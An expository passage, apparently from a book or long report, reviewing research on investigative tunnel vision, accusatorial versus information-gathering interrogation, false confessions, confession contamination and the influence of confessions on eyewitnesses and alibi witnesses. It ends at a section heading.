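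The experiments are less open to this criticism, because the researchers varied the theory and held the evidence constant. Faulting the Norfolk detectives does not depend on hindsight either, since they had each DNA result before they arrested the next man. They may have been justified in concentrating on Williams for the first few days, but their mistake was to do so with no result in mind that would make them stop.

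### Ways to keep alternatives open

The simplest remedy is to consider the opposite. O'Brien and Ellsworth asked some readers who had named a suspect to explain how that person might be innocent. These readers showed no more bias than readers who had never named anyone. Asking readers to name two more suspects did not help, perhaps because they could list the names without questioning their first choice.

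Considering the opposite is harder in a police force. After a notorious wrongful conviction, the Netherlands introduced official contrarians to challenge the team in major investigations. Interviews and case files suggest that they often give sound advice but seldom change the course of a case. Some also want to become detectives or stay on good terms with colleagues, which makes it awkward to press an unwelcome point.

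A more structured remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts at the CIA. The analyst lists all reasonable explanations in a table, judges every item of evidence against each one, ignores items that fit all of them equally well, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. An analyst might fill in part of the table for O'Brien's file like this:

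| Evidence | Briggs | The nephew | An unknown robber |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim had fired Briggs | Fits | No bearing | No bearing |
| Gun of the right calibre in Briggs's flat | Fits | No bearing | No bearing |
| The nephew will inherit half the fortune | No bearing | Fits | No bearing |
| A man unlike Briggs tried to pawn similar goods | Counts against | No bearing | Fits |

Briggs has the most evidence in his column, but he is also the only one with an item that counts against his guilt. The table shows that police have collected hardly anything that could rule out the nephew or a robber. It is less certain whether using such a table leads to better decisions. Eric Rassin (2018) had some success in reducing tunnel vision with a pen-and-paper form that asks how well the same evidence supports different hypotheses, and in another study a checklist reduced confirmation bias among students.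 But Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, point out that most research on confirmation bias uses abstract tasks with only a few items of evidence, unlike a criminal investigation. The method also leaves the judgments to the analyst, who can rate elastic evidence to suit a favourite suspect or leave the true explanation out of the table.

Changing the decision-maker addresses escalation of commitment more directly, because a newcomer has no past decision to defend. The change could come at the arrest. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin studied an arrangement in which one officer decides to apprehend a suspect and another interrogates him. The newcomer should also remain unaware of the team's theory for as long as possible. When José Kerstholt and Aletta Eikelboom asked independent crime analysts to review a case, knowing the team's working hypothesis influenced the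 analysts' conclusions, and experienced analysts were no less influenced than new ones.

Rossmo and Pollock think independent review may be the best remedy for cognitive bias, since outsiders notice more mistakes and are more willing to mention them. They cite the practice in England, where a senior detective from outside the case reviews a murder that remains unsolved after a certain time. In the Norfolk case, however, police believed within a day that they had solved the murder, so such a review would not have begun. A review could catch this kind of error only if it were triggered by contradictory evidence in a supposedly solved case, such as a DNA result that excludes the man who confessed.

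## Questioning a suspect: accusatorial and information-gathering methods

A detective who has settled on the wrong person will usually question that person next. How the detective treats the suspect's denials depends on the method. In an accusatorial interrogation, police presume guilt and use confrontation and persuasion to seek a confession. In an information-gathering interview, they ask open questions to obtain a full account, which they then test against other evidence. Schell-Leugers and colleagues (2026) describe a confession as a valuable outcome of such an interview but not its main goal.

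Questioners who presume that a suspect is guilty can make the suspect seem guilty. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which some participants committed a mock crime and others did not. Questioners whom the researchers led to expect guilt asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession. This made the suspects sound defensive, and people who later heard recordings of the questioning judged them guilty even when they were innocent.

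### The Reid technique and PEACE

The best-known accusatorial method is the Reid technique, which John Reid and Fred Inbau developed in the United States from the 1940s, as police there were replacing beatings with psychological pressure. The main alternative is PEACE, which police officers, psychologists and lawyers designed in England and Wales. Police there introduced it in 1992, after the wrongful convictions of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six for terrorist bombings.

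| Stage | Reid technique | PEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Review the evidence and likely motives, and choose details to withhold | Plan the interview |
| Opening | Chat about background, partly to observe the suspect's normal behaviour | Build rapport and explain the ground rules |
| Account | Ask for the suspect's story, then follow up with questions, some designed to reveal deception | Obtain a complete account and test it against other evidence |
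| Next decision | Drop the suspect, keep investigating or begin an interrogation | No separate accusatory stage |
| End | Turn an admission into a written or recorded confession | Close the interview and evaluate it |

The Reid interrogation has nine steps, according to John E. Reid and Associates' *A Description of The Reid Technique*. The investigator confronts the suspect and then develops a "theme", a moral excuse for the crime, such as provocation by the victim. He deals with denials and objections, holds the suspect's attention and responds when the suspect becomes passive. He then asks an "alternative question", such as whether the suspect planned the crime or acted on impulse, to which either answer is an admission. The last two steps are to obtain the details and record the confession.

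Kassin and colleagues describe the same steps more harshly. In their account, the investigator states with certainty that the suspect is guilty, rejects every denial and may present false evidence. Psychologists call this pressure "maximisation" and the sympathy and excuses "minimisation".

The methods overlap at the interview stage, where investigators using either may hold back evidence until the suspect has given an account. John E. Reid and Associates' *Correcting Misinformation About the Reid Technique* (2025) gives the example of an estate agent shot at home on a Saturday. His colleague Dennis says he has not visited the house for at least a month, but a neighbour's video shows him going in that morning. If police had started with the video, Dennis could have adjusted his story to fit it, and if he were innocent, he would have lost the chance to mention the visit unprompted. His lie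 is important evidence, but he might be hiding something other than murder. A PEACE interviewer would ask him to explain the contradiction and then check his explanation. A Reid investigator could do the same, or could decide there was enough evidence to begin accusing him.

That decision may depend partly on how the suspect behaves. In one Reid question, the detective asks what should happen to the culprit, on the theory that truthful people suggest a strong punishment and liars hedge. Kassin and colleagues report that answers to these questions do not predict guilt, and that ordinary people detect lies with 54% accuracy on average. Training and experience do not significantly improve accuracy. If a detective were 54% accurate with both liars and truthful people, an impression of lying would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability of lying to 54%.

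John E. Reid and Associates reply that the studies used unmotivated subjects and interviewers without proper training, and usually did not establish each person's normal behaviour first. They also say no behaviour is unique to lying, and that a conflict between the suspect's story and the evidence matters more than demeanour. Investigators who follow that advice will seldom need to rely on demeanour.

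### Why innocent people confess

In 1985 Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman divided false confessions into three types. One type is the voluntary false confession, which a person makes without police pressure, for example to gain notoriety, to protect someone, or because they cannot separate fact from fantasy. Between 1993 and 2000 Sture Bergwall, a Swedish psychiatric patient, confessed to more than 30 murders, and courts convicted him of eight before he was cleared. In one study, 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, about half of them to protect another person.

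In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to escape the interrogation or to gain a benefit such as sleep or permission to go home. Five teenagers confessed after long interrogations about the 1989 attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park. They retracted their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them. Years later a serial rapist admitted that he alone had attacked her, and DNA tests confirmed it.

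An internalised false confession is one that the suspect comes to believe, at least for a time. In 1973 Peter Reilly, aged 18, found his mother dying of knife wounds. Police told him he had failed an infallible polygraph test. He began to doubt his memory, then reasoned that he must have killed her, and then described cutting her throat. A court convicted him, but he was exonerated soon afterwards.

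Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski (2024), in *False Confessions*, propose another type, the leverage false confession. In this type, police tell a suspect that someone else has implicated him, perhaps truthfully, and he admits a smaller role because he thinks nobody will believe a denial. The Rupp daughter who confessed after hearing that two others had nearly fits this description.

*The Psychology of Confessions* lists youth, intellectual disability, mental illness and a tendency to comply or accept suggestions as factors that make people more vulnerable to confessing falsely. Tired people are at risk too. In one experiment, students who had stayed awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession in the morning than those who had slept.

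Long interrogations are also common in known false confession cases. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo studied 125 proven false confessions, and the interrogations whose length was known averaged 16.3 hours. North American investigators estimated that their typical interrogation lasted 1.6 hours. The comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because most interrogations concern less serious crimes and nobody has compared these cases with equally serious ones that ended in true confessions.

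### Two laboratory experiments

Researchers can study false confessions safely only by accusing people of something minor. In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel published the first such experiment in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*. Students typed what a researcher read aloud, and were told not to touch the ALT key because it would crash the computer. The computer crashed although none of them had touched the key. The researcher then accused them of pressing it and asked them to sign a confession.

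When an assistant posing as a witness falsely claimed to have seen the student press the key, 94% of students signed a confession, compared with 48% when she said she had not seen it. Among students who had typed quickly and were accused by the witness, all signed. They were also more likely than the other students to believe they were guilty and to invent details of how they had pressed the key.

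The students could easily have hit the wrong key by accident, so many were probably unsure whether they had. In a later study, researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, and none confessed, even when a false witness claimed to have seen them do it. The computer experiment also had no guilty participants, so it could not show whether an interrogation method separates the guilty from the innocent.

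Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, dealt with both problems. They paired each student with an assistant posing as another student, and told the pair to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In the guilty condition, the assistant asked for help with a problem meant to be solved alone, and most students gave it. In the innocent condition, she did not ask. An experimenter who did not know the student's condition then accused each student of sharing answers, and said the professor was upset and might treat this as cheating.

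The experimenter asked every student to sign a confession, but varied his approach. With some he used only minimisation, expressing sympathy and saying that they surely had not realised how serious it was. He offered others only a deal, in which they would return for an unpaid session and the matter would probably be settled quickly. The rest received both or neither. The last column shows how many times more likely guilty students were to confess than innocent ones.

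| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

This ratio is the likelihood ratio of a confession. If the probability of guilt were 50% beforehand, a confession obtained with neither tactic would raise it to 88%, but one obtained with both would raise it to only 67%.

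The tactics also made guilty suspects more likely to confess. Using both tactics on 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects would produce 41 more true confessions and 37 more false ones. With 90 guilty suspects and 10 innocent ones, the increase would be about 37 true confessions and 4 false ones. The case for pressure therefore depends on how well police choose whom to interrogate, which is another reason their trust in demeanour matters.

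The exact ratios are uncertain because the analysis included 296 students, or about 37 for each combination of guilt and tactic. The 6% therefore represents about two people, and one more false confession would have reduced the ratio of 7.7 to between 5 and 6. The effects of the tactics also did not differ significantly between guilty and innocent students. Russano and colleagues excluded 18 students who did not follow the guilt manipulation, mostly because they refused to cheat, and this may have made the guilty and innocent groups less comparable.

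### What the experiments show together

Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2012) combined the early research in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, which covered 12 experiments and 5 field studies. Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024) updated the review under the same title with 29 experiments and dropped the field studies. Both reviews compared the two methods with each other and with direct questioning, in which the interviewer asks whether the person did it.

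The table gives the 2024 results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the first method produced more confessions than the second. For example, if 10% of innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, an odds ratio of 4.41 would mean that about 33% confessed under accusation. The estimates also use indirect evidence, so a study comparing accusation with direct questioning contributes to the comparison between accusation and information-gathering.

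| Comparison | Studies comparing them directly | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confessions: accusatorial against information-gathering | 7 | 4.41 | 1.77 to 10.97 |
| False confessions: accusatorial against direct | 20 | 3.03 | 1.83 to 5.02 |
| False confessions: information-gathering against direct | 4 | 0.69 | 0.27 to 1.78 |
| True confessions: accusatorial against information-gathering | 5 | 0.55 | 0.29 to 1.05 |
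| True confessions: accusatorial against direct | 12 | 1.33 | 0.85 to 2.10 |
| True confessions: information-gathering against direct | 5 | 2.43 | 1.29 to 4.59 |

The experiments are good evidence that accusatorial questioning increases false confessions. They provide no evidence that police would get fewer true confessions by switching to information-gathering, although only five studies directly compared true confessions under the two methods. The 2012 review found that accusatorial questioning produced significantly more true confessions than direct questioning, but in the larger set of studies this advantage was small and not statistically significant.

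Catlin and colleagues say that the effects are generally smaller than in the 2012 review. However, their conversion to that review's scale appears to use base-10 logarithms instead of the natural logarithms it requires, which more than halves the new figures. With natural logarithms, the effect of accusatorial versus information-gathering questioning on false confessions is about 0.9, compared with 0.77 in the 2012 review.

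More seriously, the results varied considerably between studies, and the pattern of results on false confessions suggests that some unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished. Their absence could exaggerate the difference between accusation and direct questioning in particular. Also, 79% of the studies used college students.

Field studies cannot settle which method is better. Those in the 2012 review found that both methods produced more confessions than direct questioning did. But the researchers did not know which suspects were guilty, so a method that persuaded more innocent people to confess would have looked successful.

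### Objections to the laboratory evidence

John E. Reid and Associates say that false confessions come from breaking their rules. The rules tell investigators not to threaten suspects, promise leniency or question them for too long, and to reassess if a suspect still denies the crime after three or four hours. Many known cases involved such conduct. The Norfolk detectives, for instance, threatened Danial Williams with the death penalty.

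The cheating experiment is harder to dismiss this way. Minimisation alone produced about as many false confessions as an explicit deal, which the Reid rules forbid. Kassin and Karlyn McNall had earlier found that people take minimising remarks as a hint of a lighter sentence, even when nobody promises one. But Russano's experimenters also suggested to students that signing was in their interest. The Reid instructions forbid investigators to suggest that a moral excuse reduces criminal responsibility, so the experiment did not test the technique exactly as its owners teach it.

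Welner and colleagues object to research based on staged exercises, arguing that the students in them "bear no resemblance to actual criminal suspects" and that experts who rely on it may mislead courts. They would rather study undisputed false confessions, using recordings and other evidence from the time to trace how a suspect moved from denial to confession. A murder suspect has far more to lose than a student accused of cheating, and Russano and colleagues themselves expected lower confession rates in real cases.

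The higher stakes of a real interrogation do not necessarily change which method is safer. They give suspects more reason to resist, but real interrogators can also apply pressure for much longer than an ethics committee would allow in an experiment. Catlin and colleagues point out that students in these experiments show physical signs of stress and do not feel free to leave. When researchers threatened legal instead of academic consequences, confession rates followed a similar pattern. It is therefore reasonable to use the experiments to compare methods, but not to predict how many real suspects will confess falsely.

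Lying to suspects about evidence has led to false confessions in real cases as well as in experiments. A detective told 17-year-old Marty Tankleff that his father had woken in hospital and named him as the attacker, though the father never regained consciousness. Tankleff confessed, and 18 years passed before he was exonerated. Such cases do not show how often the same lie leads a guilty person to tell the truth.

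### What the law allows

American police may generally lie to adult suspects about the evidence. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), officers falsely told a suspect that his accomplice had confessed. The Supreme Court allowed his confession as evidence because, considering all the circumstances, he had given it voluntarily. Judges can exclude confessions that police obtain through violence, threats or promises, but whether a suspect spoke voluntarily is a separate question from whether he told the truth.

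Since 2021 several states, including Illinois, Oregon and Utah, have restricted the use of deception when questioning minors. Catlin and colleagues counted seven states with such bans in 2024. They recommend avoiding accusatorial methods with suspects of any age, since most participants in the experiments were adults. John E. Reid and Associates now advise that investigators should generally not misrepresent conclusive evidence, citing recent court decisions and legislation.

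England and Wales changed their rules after a 1972 London case in which three boys aged 14 to 18 confessed to arson and two of them also confessed to murdering a man who lived in the building. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions three years later. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act, in force since 1986, gives detained suspects at least eight hours of continuous rest in every 24. Police must record interviews, and children and vulnerable adults should have an "appropriate adult" to advise them and check that the interview is fair.

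These rules did not stop officers from pursuing confessions with tactics like those used in America. Studies of recorded interviews found less confrontation only after PEACE training began. Under PEACE, officers may still question a suspect persistently, even one who chooses to remain silent, but they must keep an open mind and treat the suspect fairly. Norway, Australia and New Zealand have also adopted the model.

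Since 2021 there has also been an international standard, the Méndez Principles, named after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations special rapporteur on torture. They call for non-coercive interviews based on rapport and the presumption of innocence, but they do not bind governments.

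## Checking whether a detailed confession is true

Pressure can explain why an innocent person says "I did it", but not how he then describes a crime he never saw. In *The Substance of False Confessions*, the law professor Brandon Garrett (2010) studied 40 people who had confessed to rapes or murders and whom DNA later cleared. In 36 of the 38 cases for which he found records, police reported that the suspect had given specific details of the crime, many of which supposedly only the culprit and the investigators knew. *Combating Contamination in Confession Cases* (Nirider, Tepfer and Drizin, 2012) reports that Garrett had expected the confessions to be vague and full of mistakes.

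Garrett's *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015) added 26 newer cases, bringing the total to 66 false confessions, 62 of them detailed. The larger Duke list, with more than 100 false confessions, shows the same pattern. Since these people were innocent, they must have learned the details from someone else, usually the police, which researchers call contamination. Police Chief Magazine's *I Did It* points out that officers wear gloves at crime scenes and keep witnesses apart, but are often less careful during interrogations.

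Garrett's studies establish that an innocent person can give a detailed and largely accurate confession, but these figures do not show how often false confessions are detailed. Every confession he studied had led to a conviction that stood until DNA testing, and suspects who got everything wrong may never have reached court. He also had no comparison group of guilty people, because nobody can tell whether a guilty suspect remembered a detail or heard it from the police.

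### How details reach the suspect

Leading questions are the clearest way for police to give a suspect details of the crime. In a Virginia murder case, detectives asked David Vasquez, who had an intellectual disability, what he had used to tie the victim's hands. Vasquez suggested ropes, then his belt, then a clothesline. "Think about the Venetian blinds, David," one detective said. Vasquez then said he had stabbed her. The detective slammed his hand on the table and shouted that Vasquez had hanged her. "Okay, so I hung her," Vasquez replied. We know about this exchange only because police recorded that part of the interrogation.

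Other corrections are gentler. The teenager Marcellius Bradford repeatedly said that another boy had hit a Chicago medical student with a brick, but police had found a bloodstained piece of concrete at the scene. A prosecutor asked him whether the brick was a piece of concrete from the ground, and he agreed. In the typed statement, "concrete" replaced "brick" throughout, with Bradford's initials beside the changes. When Bradford later testified against the other boy, he said "brick" again, and the prosecutor had to correct him again.

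A suspect can also guess until the police stop objecting. Officers asked Byron Halsey, accused of murdering two children, what he had used to drive nails into one child's head. He said a crowbar, then a hammer, then a chair, and finally the right answer, a brick. An officer testified that nobody had suggested the brick to him. *Characteristics of Exoneree Confessions* (Garrett, 2010) quotes the same officer describing how Halsey estimated the length of a pair of scissors. Halsey first said about a foot. Officers told him the scissors were not that long, so he shortened his estimate until it matched the length of a cigarette.

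Suspects learn many details at once from photographs and visits to the scene. Ada JoAnn Taylor, one of six people wrongly convicted over a killing in Beatrice, Nebraska, watched a video of the scene and read other suspects' statements. When a lawyer asked which of her memories the police had not suggested, she could not think of any. Police took suspects to the scene in 14 of Garrett's 38 cases, and nobody recorded these visits.

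News reports and rumours are another possible source, but Garrett found only one case in which the suspect might have learned a crucial secret that way. Eddie Joe Lloyd, a psychiatric patient in Michigan, knew that the killer had left a green bottle at the scene. He later said he had overheard someone mention it in a shop. He also said a detective had asked him what brand of jeans the victim wore and corrected him when he guessed wrong.

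Lucky guesses explain only the more ordinary details. Nicholas Yarris told Pennsylvania police that a murdered woman had been raped and that her car had a brown landau roof. He might have guessed the first detail, but he was much less likely to guess the second.

Officers in 27 of the 38 cases testified that they had not disclosed the facts. Some may have lied, but others probably did not realise that they had disclosed anything. The American detective Jim Trainum has described how he and his colleagues, convinced that a suspect was guilty, showed her their evidence to demonstrate how strong the case was. She later repeated details from it in her confession. They discovered their mistake only because they had filmed the interrogation.

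Even interviewers without police training can reveal crime details to a suspect. In *Facts Only the Perpetrator Could Have Known?*, Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) asked volunteers to question guilty and innocent suspects about a staged crime. The volunteers disclosed details of the crime, and innocent suspects repeated them in their confessions.

### Why the details convince people

The psychologists Sara Appleby, Lisa Hasel and Saul Kassin analysed 20 known false confessions. Most described sights and sounds from the crime, and many gave a motive. In a follow-up experiment, mock jurors were more confident of guilt when a confession contained such details. The story model would predict this, because a confession that covers motive, act and aftermath gives jurors a complete story in the defendant's own words.

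Judges find such details convincing too. Earl Washington, a Virginia farmhand with an intellectual disability, came within nine days of execution for a rape and murder he did not commit. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction partly because his confession seemed to come from someone "familiar with the minutiae" of the crime. Courts also gave confessions more weight than DNA tests, convicting 19 of the 66 people in Garrett's combined group after the tests had excluded them.

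A Pennsylvania jury convicted Bruce Godschalk of two rapes after the prosecutor argued that nobody could have guessed so many non-public facts. That was probably true, but the jury also needed to weigh guilt against the possibility that detectives had told him those facts.

### What a correct detail is worth

A likelihood ratio shows how much it matters whether the police told the suspect a detail. Suppose a guilty suspect who confesses would mention a certain non-public detail 90% of the time. An innocent suspect would guess it 1% of the time, but would repeat it 90% of the time if the police had told him. The table uses a 20% probability of guilt before the suspect mentioned the detail.

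| Chance that police told the suspect | Likelihood ratio of the correct detail | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 96% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but the steep fall between the first two rows does not depend on their exact values. If the detail is hard to guess, an innocent person who knows it probably learned it through disclosure, even if the chance of disclosure was small.

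Extra correct details add little evidence of guilt, because an officer who discloses one may well disclose the rest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the police told an innocent suspect five such details and a 90% chance that they told him none. If they told him none, his chance of guessing all five is one in ten billion. Yet five correct details have a combined likelihood ratio of only 10, compared with 9 for a single detail. On these assumptions, even a hundred correct details could not raise the ratio above 10. A long and accurate confession therefore proves little until someone has ruled out contamination.

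A detail that the police did not know is much stronger evidence. Suppose a suspect names the spot where he threw a knife into a river, and divers find it there. If a guilty suspect would name the right spot half the time and an innocent one only once in a thousand times, a correct answer is 500 times as likely from a guilty suspect. That would raise the probability of guilt from 20% to over 99%. The remaining doubt is mainly that he could be innocent and have learned of the knife from the real culprit or seen it himself.

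The police must also show that they did not already know the detail. Jeffrey Deskovic, a New York teenager, reportedly said that he had hit a murdered classmate with a Gatorade bottle. Officers testified that they searched the scene the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap. The prosecutor presented this as proof of guilt, but DNA later identified another man, who confessed. Garrett thinks the police most likely gave Deskovic the facts of the crime. Even if they did not, the cap was weak confirmation that a bottle was used as a weapon, because bottle caps are common litter on paths.

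In another case, a Louisiana sergeant testified that Dennis Brown had correctly described the colour of a rape victim's couch, and that the sergeant himself had not known it. Another officer could still have known the colour and told Brown. To rule out contamination, a court needs dated records of what everyone on the investigation knew.

### A way to check a confession

The American researchers Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo proposed judging a confession by its post-admission narrative, which is the account a suspect gives after saying that he did it. The more closely this narrative fits the facts without help from the police, the more reliable the confession. A lawyer or investigator could apply the test as follows:

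1. List every factual claim in the confession, including wrong and trivial ones, and compare each with the other evidence.
2. Find out who mentioned it first, using the records of every conversation, including those in cars and at the scene. If there is no record, assume that the police might have supplied it.
3. Look for other sources, such as news reports, local rumours, other suspects or the suspect's own acquaintance with the victim.
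4. Look for claims that led police to evidence they did not already have.
5. Count the errors, and note whether the suspect corrected them unprompted.

Applied to Earl Washington's confession, this check would have given a very different impression from the one the appeals court formed.

| Subject | What Washington said | Comparison with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | She was black and short | She was white and tall |
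| The stabbing | He stabbed her a few times | The killer stabbed her dozens of times |
| Other people in the flat | He saw nobody | Her two children were there |
| Location of the flat | He pointed to the wrong end of the complex | He agreed after an officer pointed to the right flat |
| Clothing | He removed her halter top | She had worn a sundress, but an early police report mentioned a halter top |
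| A shirt at the scene | It was his, and a patch was missing | Officers had already shown him the shirt |

The halter top is especially revealing because a culprit would have no reason to make the same mistake as a police report, whereas a suspect who got his information from the police easily could. The shirt was the prosecution's best evidence because the police had never made it public. Washington said he had left it in the bedroom because it had blood on it, but laboratory staff had cut out the stains before he saw it. Almost ten years after the conviction, one of the interrogators admitted that he or his colleague must have mentioned the shirt first. A civil jury later found that this officer had fabricated evidence and awarded Washington $2.25 million.

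True confessions can also contain errors, because guilty people forget, lie and play down their crimes. Garrett found statements that contradicted the known facts in at least 28 of the 38 cases, but nobody knows how many errors an average true confession contains. An error is stronger evidence that a confession is false when it concerns something the culprit could hardly have missed, such as the victim's race. Prosecutors tended to explain errors away. Halsey's prosecutor, for example, argued that his wrong answers were attempts to mislead the police. If accurate details are also treated as proof of guilt, no answer could count in the suspect's favour.

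The test is of little use when a suspect gives no details. After officers falsely told Johnny Williams that they had him on video and that his DNA matched, he said only that he guessed he had done it. The test is also hard to apply to people who knew the victim or the place. Police emphasized Anthony Johnson's remark that he would not have killed his girlfriend with "the pick and fork". Johnson testified that an officer had told him she was stabbed, and that he knew she kept an ice pick and a fork under her pillow for protection.

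### Holding facts back

Investigators can make a confession easier to test by deciding in advance which facts to keep secret. The Reid technique's manual advises them to list these facts in the case file so that every investigator knows what to withhold. It also tells them to ask open questions, such as "What happened next?", and let the suspect supply the details.

A shared list also gives every interrogator the answers, and an interrogator who knows a fact can reveal it, even by looking pleased when the suspect gets it right. Police could therefore give the main interviewer only the information needed to conduct the interview and have a colleague check the answers afterwards. A small team may find this difficult, and an uninformed interviewer may miss a useful follow-up question. But this approach would have helped in the case of Lafonso Rollins, an innocent man who picked a victim's photograph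 out of a series. The jury saw the photograph with his initials on it. Garrett suspects that someone had given Rollins a cue, perhaps without meaning to.

### What recording can and cannot do

A complete recording shows who mentioned each detail first, so a court doesn't have to choose between the suspect's word and the detective's. Viewers seem able to use this information. In two studies reported in *Contaminated Confessions*, participants noticed whether the interrogator or the suspect had introduced important details, and whether the details matched the facts of the crime.

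Partial recordings can mislead. Police recorded some of the questioning in 22 of Garrett's 38 cases, often only after the suspect had confessed. On Godschalk's tape, he says without prompting that the window he climbed through had a screen on it. The detective asks whether he is putting words in Godschalk's mouth, and Godschalk says no. But the detective himself said he had asked Godschalk about a screen before the tape was running. In the Beatrice case, a deputy sheriff switched off the video for 50 minutes when Thomas Winslow said he knew nothing more. Winslow spoke to his lawyer during the break, then claimed to remember entering the victim's flat.

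Apparently only one of the 66 interrogations in Garrett's combined group, Johnny Williams's, was recorded in full, and Williams gave no details of the crime. Full recording makes contamination harder to hide, but one case is not enough to show that the recording prevented it.

The law has changed considerably since most of these convictions. Kassin and colleagues report that about 30 American states now require police to video-record interrogations of suspects in custody, for some or all crimes. They recommend recording every suspect interview in full, from a neutral camera angle, because the angle can affect how viewers judge a confession. Recording only suspects in custody misses earlier conversations, in which police may already have disclosed facts about the crime. Many police departments that record voluntarily have reported good experiences, although some people worry that cameras will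 discourage guilty suspects from talking.

A recording is also of little use if the judge considers only whether the suspect confessed voluntarily. The judge in Vasquez's case excluded his first statements but admitted a later one, even though detectives had been recorded correcting his answers. The judge did so chiefly because police had by then told Vasquez of his rights to silence and a lawyer.

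### Sture Bergwall

Sture Bergwall, a Swedish psychiatric patient then known as Thomas Quick, falsely confessed to many murders. Courts convicted him of eight in six trials between 1994 and 2001. No eyewitness or DNA evidence tied him to the killings, so the courts relied heavily on his apparent knowledge of the crimes. The journalist Hannes Råstam later compared the verdicts with the interrogation records and films of Bergwall's visits to the scenes.

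One of the eight victims was Therese Johannesen, a nine-year-old who disappeared from a housing estate in Drammen, Norway, in 1988. Bergwall at first said she was fair-haired, but her hair was dark. He described her neighbourhood as a village of small houses, when she had lived among large blocks of flats. His account became more accurate over many interviews. He was taking large doses of tranquillisers and discussing the murders in therapy. He had also read about unsolved cases in newspapers, sometimes on trips to a library in Stockholm. Checking who first mentioned each detail would have revealed several possible sources for his knowledge.

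The search for new evidence should have raised further doubts. Bergwall said he had disposed of parts of the girl's body in a small lake, but police drained it and found no remains. They did find burnt fragments in a forest he had pointed out, and two experts identified some as pieces of a child's bone. This seemed to be the strongest kind of confirmation, because he had given police a detail they didn't know and it had led them to physical evidence. But laboratory staff tested the fragments years later and found wood and glue instead of bone.

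Bergwall withdrew his confessions in 2008, after Råstam confronted him with the films. Swedish courts then reopened the cases one by one, and prosecutors dropped the last charge in 2013. The transcripts and films that exposed the errors had existed since the original investigations, but according to Råstam, the trial courts had seen only selected parts. Bergwall had wanted to be convicted, and his lawyer did not challenge the confessions, so nobody in the courtroom had a reason to ask for the rest.

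## Keeping witnesses and examiners independent of a confession

Checking a confession against other evidence is a poor test if the people who produced that evidence already knew about the confession. Barry Laughman confessed to the rape and murder of an elderly neighbour in Pennsylvania. The rapist had type A blood and Laughman had type B, which should have made detectives doubt the confession. Instead, a chemist came up with theories to reconcile the blood with the confession, as the psychologist Jeff Kukucka recounts in *Combating Confirmation Bias*, and Laughman spent 16 years in prison.

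Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) use the term "forensic confirmation bias" for the influence of case information or expectations on how an examiner reads physical evidence. Confessions can affect witnesses in a similar way. An unsure eyewitness may become certain after learning of a confession, and a friend may withdraw an alibi. At trial, the fact-finder may then count the same confession several times, first directly and again through the evidence it influenced.

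### Eyewitnesses

In 2009, Lisa Hasel and Saul Kassin tested how confessions affect eyewitnesses. They showed 206 students a staged theft and asked them to pick the thief from a line-up that did not include him. Two days later, they told the students that certain men in the line-up had confessed to the theft or denied it. Sixty-one percent of the students who had picked one man changed their choice after hearing that another had confessed. Half of those who had correctly picked nobody chose a man after hearing that he had confessed.

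A court wants to know what an eyewitness saw. After hearing of the confession, these students could reasonably think that the man who confessed was the thief, but the news added nothing to their memory of the theft. In ASIS International's *Confessions Corrupting Witnesses* (2009), Hasel argues that jurors should treat a confession and an identification that resulted from it as a single piece of evidence. Robert Shomer, who has testified as an eyewitness expert in more than a thousand trials, goes further and calls the independence of evidence a "fiction". That is too sweeping, since a witness who identifies someone before any arrest cannot have been influenced by a later confession.

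### Alibi witnesses

In 1986 a court wrongly convicted John Kogut of raping and murdering a 16-year-old girl. He had falsely confessed during an 18-hour interrogation. At the time of the crime he was at his girlfriend's birthday party, and many people there were at first willing to say so, but none of them testified. According to Palo Alto University's *Et tu, friend?*, they may have started to doubt their memories after hearing that he had confessed.

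Stéphanie Marion and colleagues (2016) tried to reproduce this in a laboratory. Each of 60 participants worked in a room with an assistant posing as another participant. The researchers then accused the assistant of stealing money from a nearby office, and the participants confirmed that she had never left the room. When told that she denied the theft, 95% stood by the alibi, compared with 45% when told that she had confessed. Only 20% did so when the experimenter hinted that supporting her might make them look like accomplices. Some people may therefore withdraw an alibi out of fear, even if they still remember the events clearly.

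Megan Kienzle and Lora Levett (2018) tested whether friends would be more loyal than strangers. They had 268 students bring a friend to a team-building session, and later told each student that either the friend or a stranger had been accused of stealing there. Students were more willing to support a friend's alibi than a stranger's, but a confession reduced support for both by a similar amount. This experiment is weaker evidence than Marion's because people kept changing teams and could not easily keep track of one another, so some of those who withdrew their support may have realised that they had never been able to vouch for the suspect.

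Other incriminating evidence can have the same effect. In *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence*, researchers staged the disappearance of an experimenter's phone, and all 109 participants at first confirmed that their partner had not left the room. Some days later, the researchers confronted them with camera footage or an eyewitness implicating the partner, which weakened their support for the alibi.

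A lost alibi is particularly hard to recover. Another examiner can recheck a fingerprint, but nobody can restore a witness's memory to what it was before she heard about the confession. If police then drop her from the case, the court may never learn that she once supported the suspect's alibi.

### Laboratory examiners

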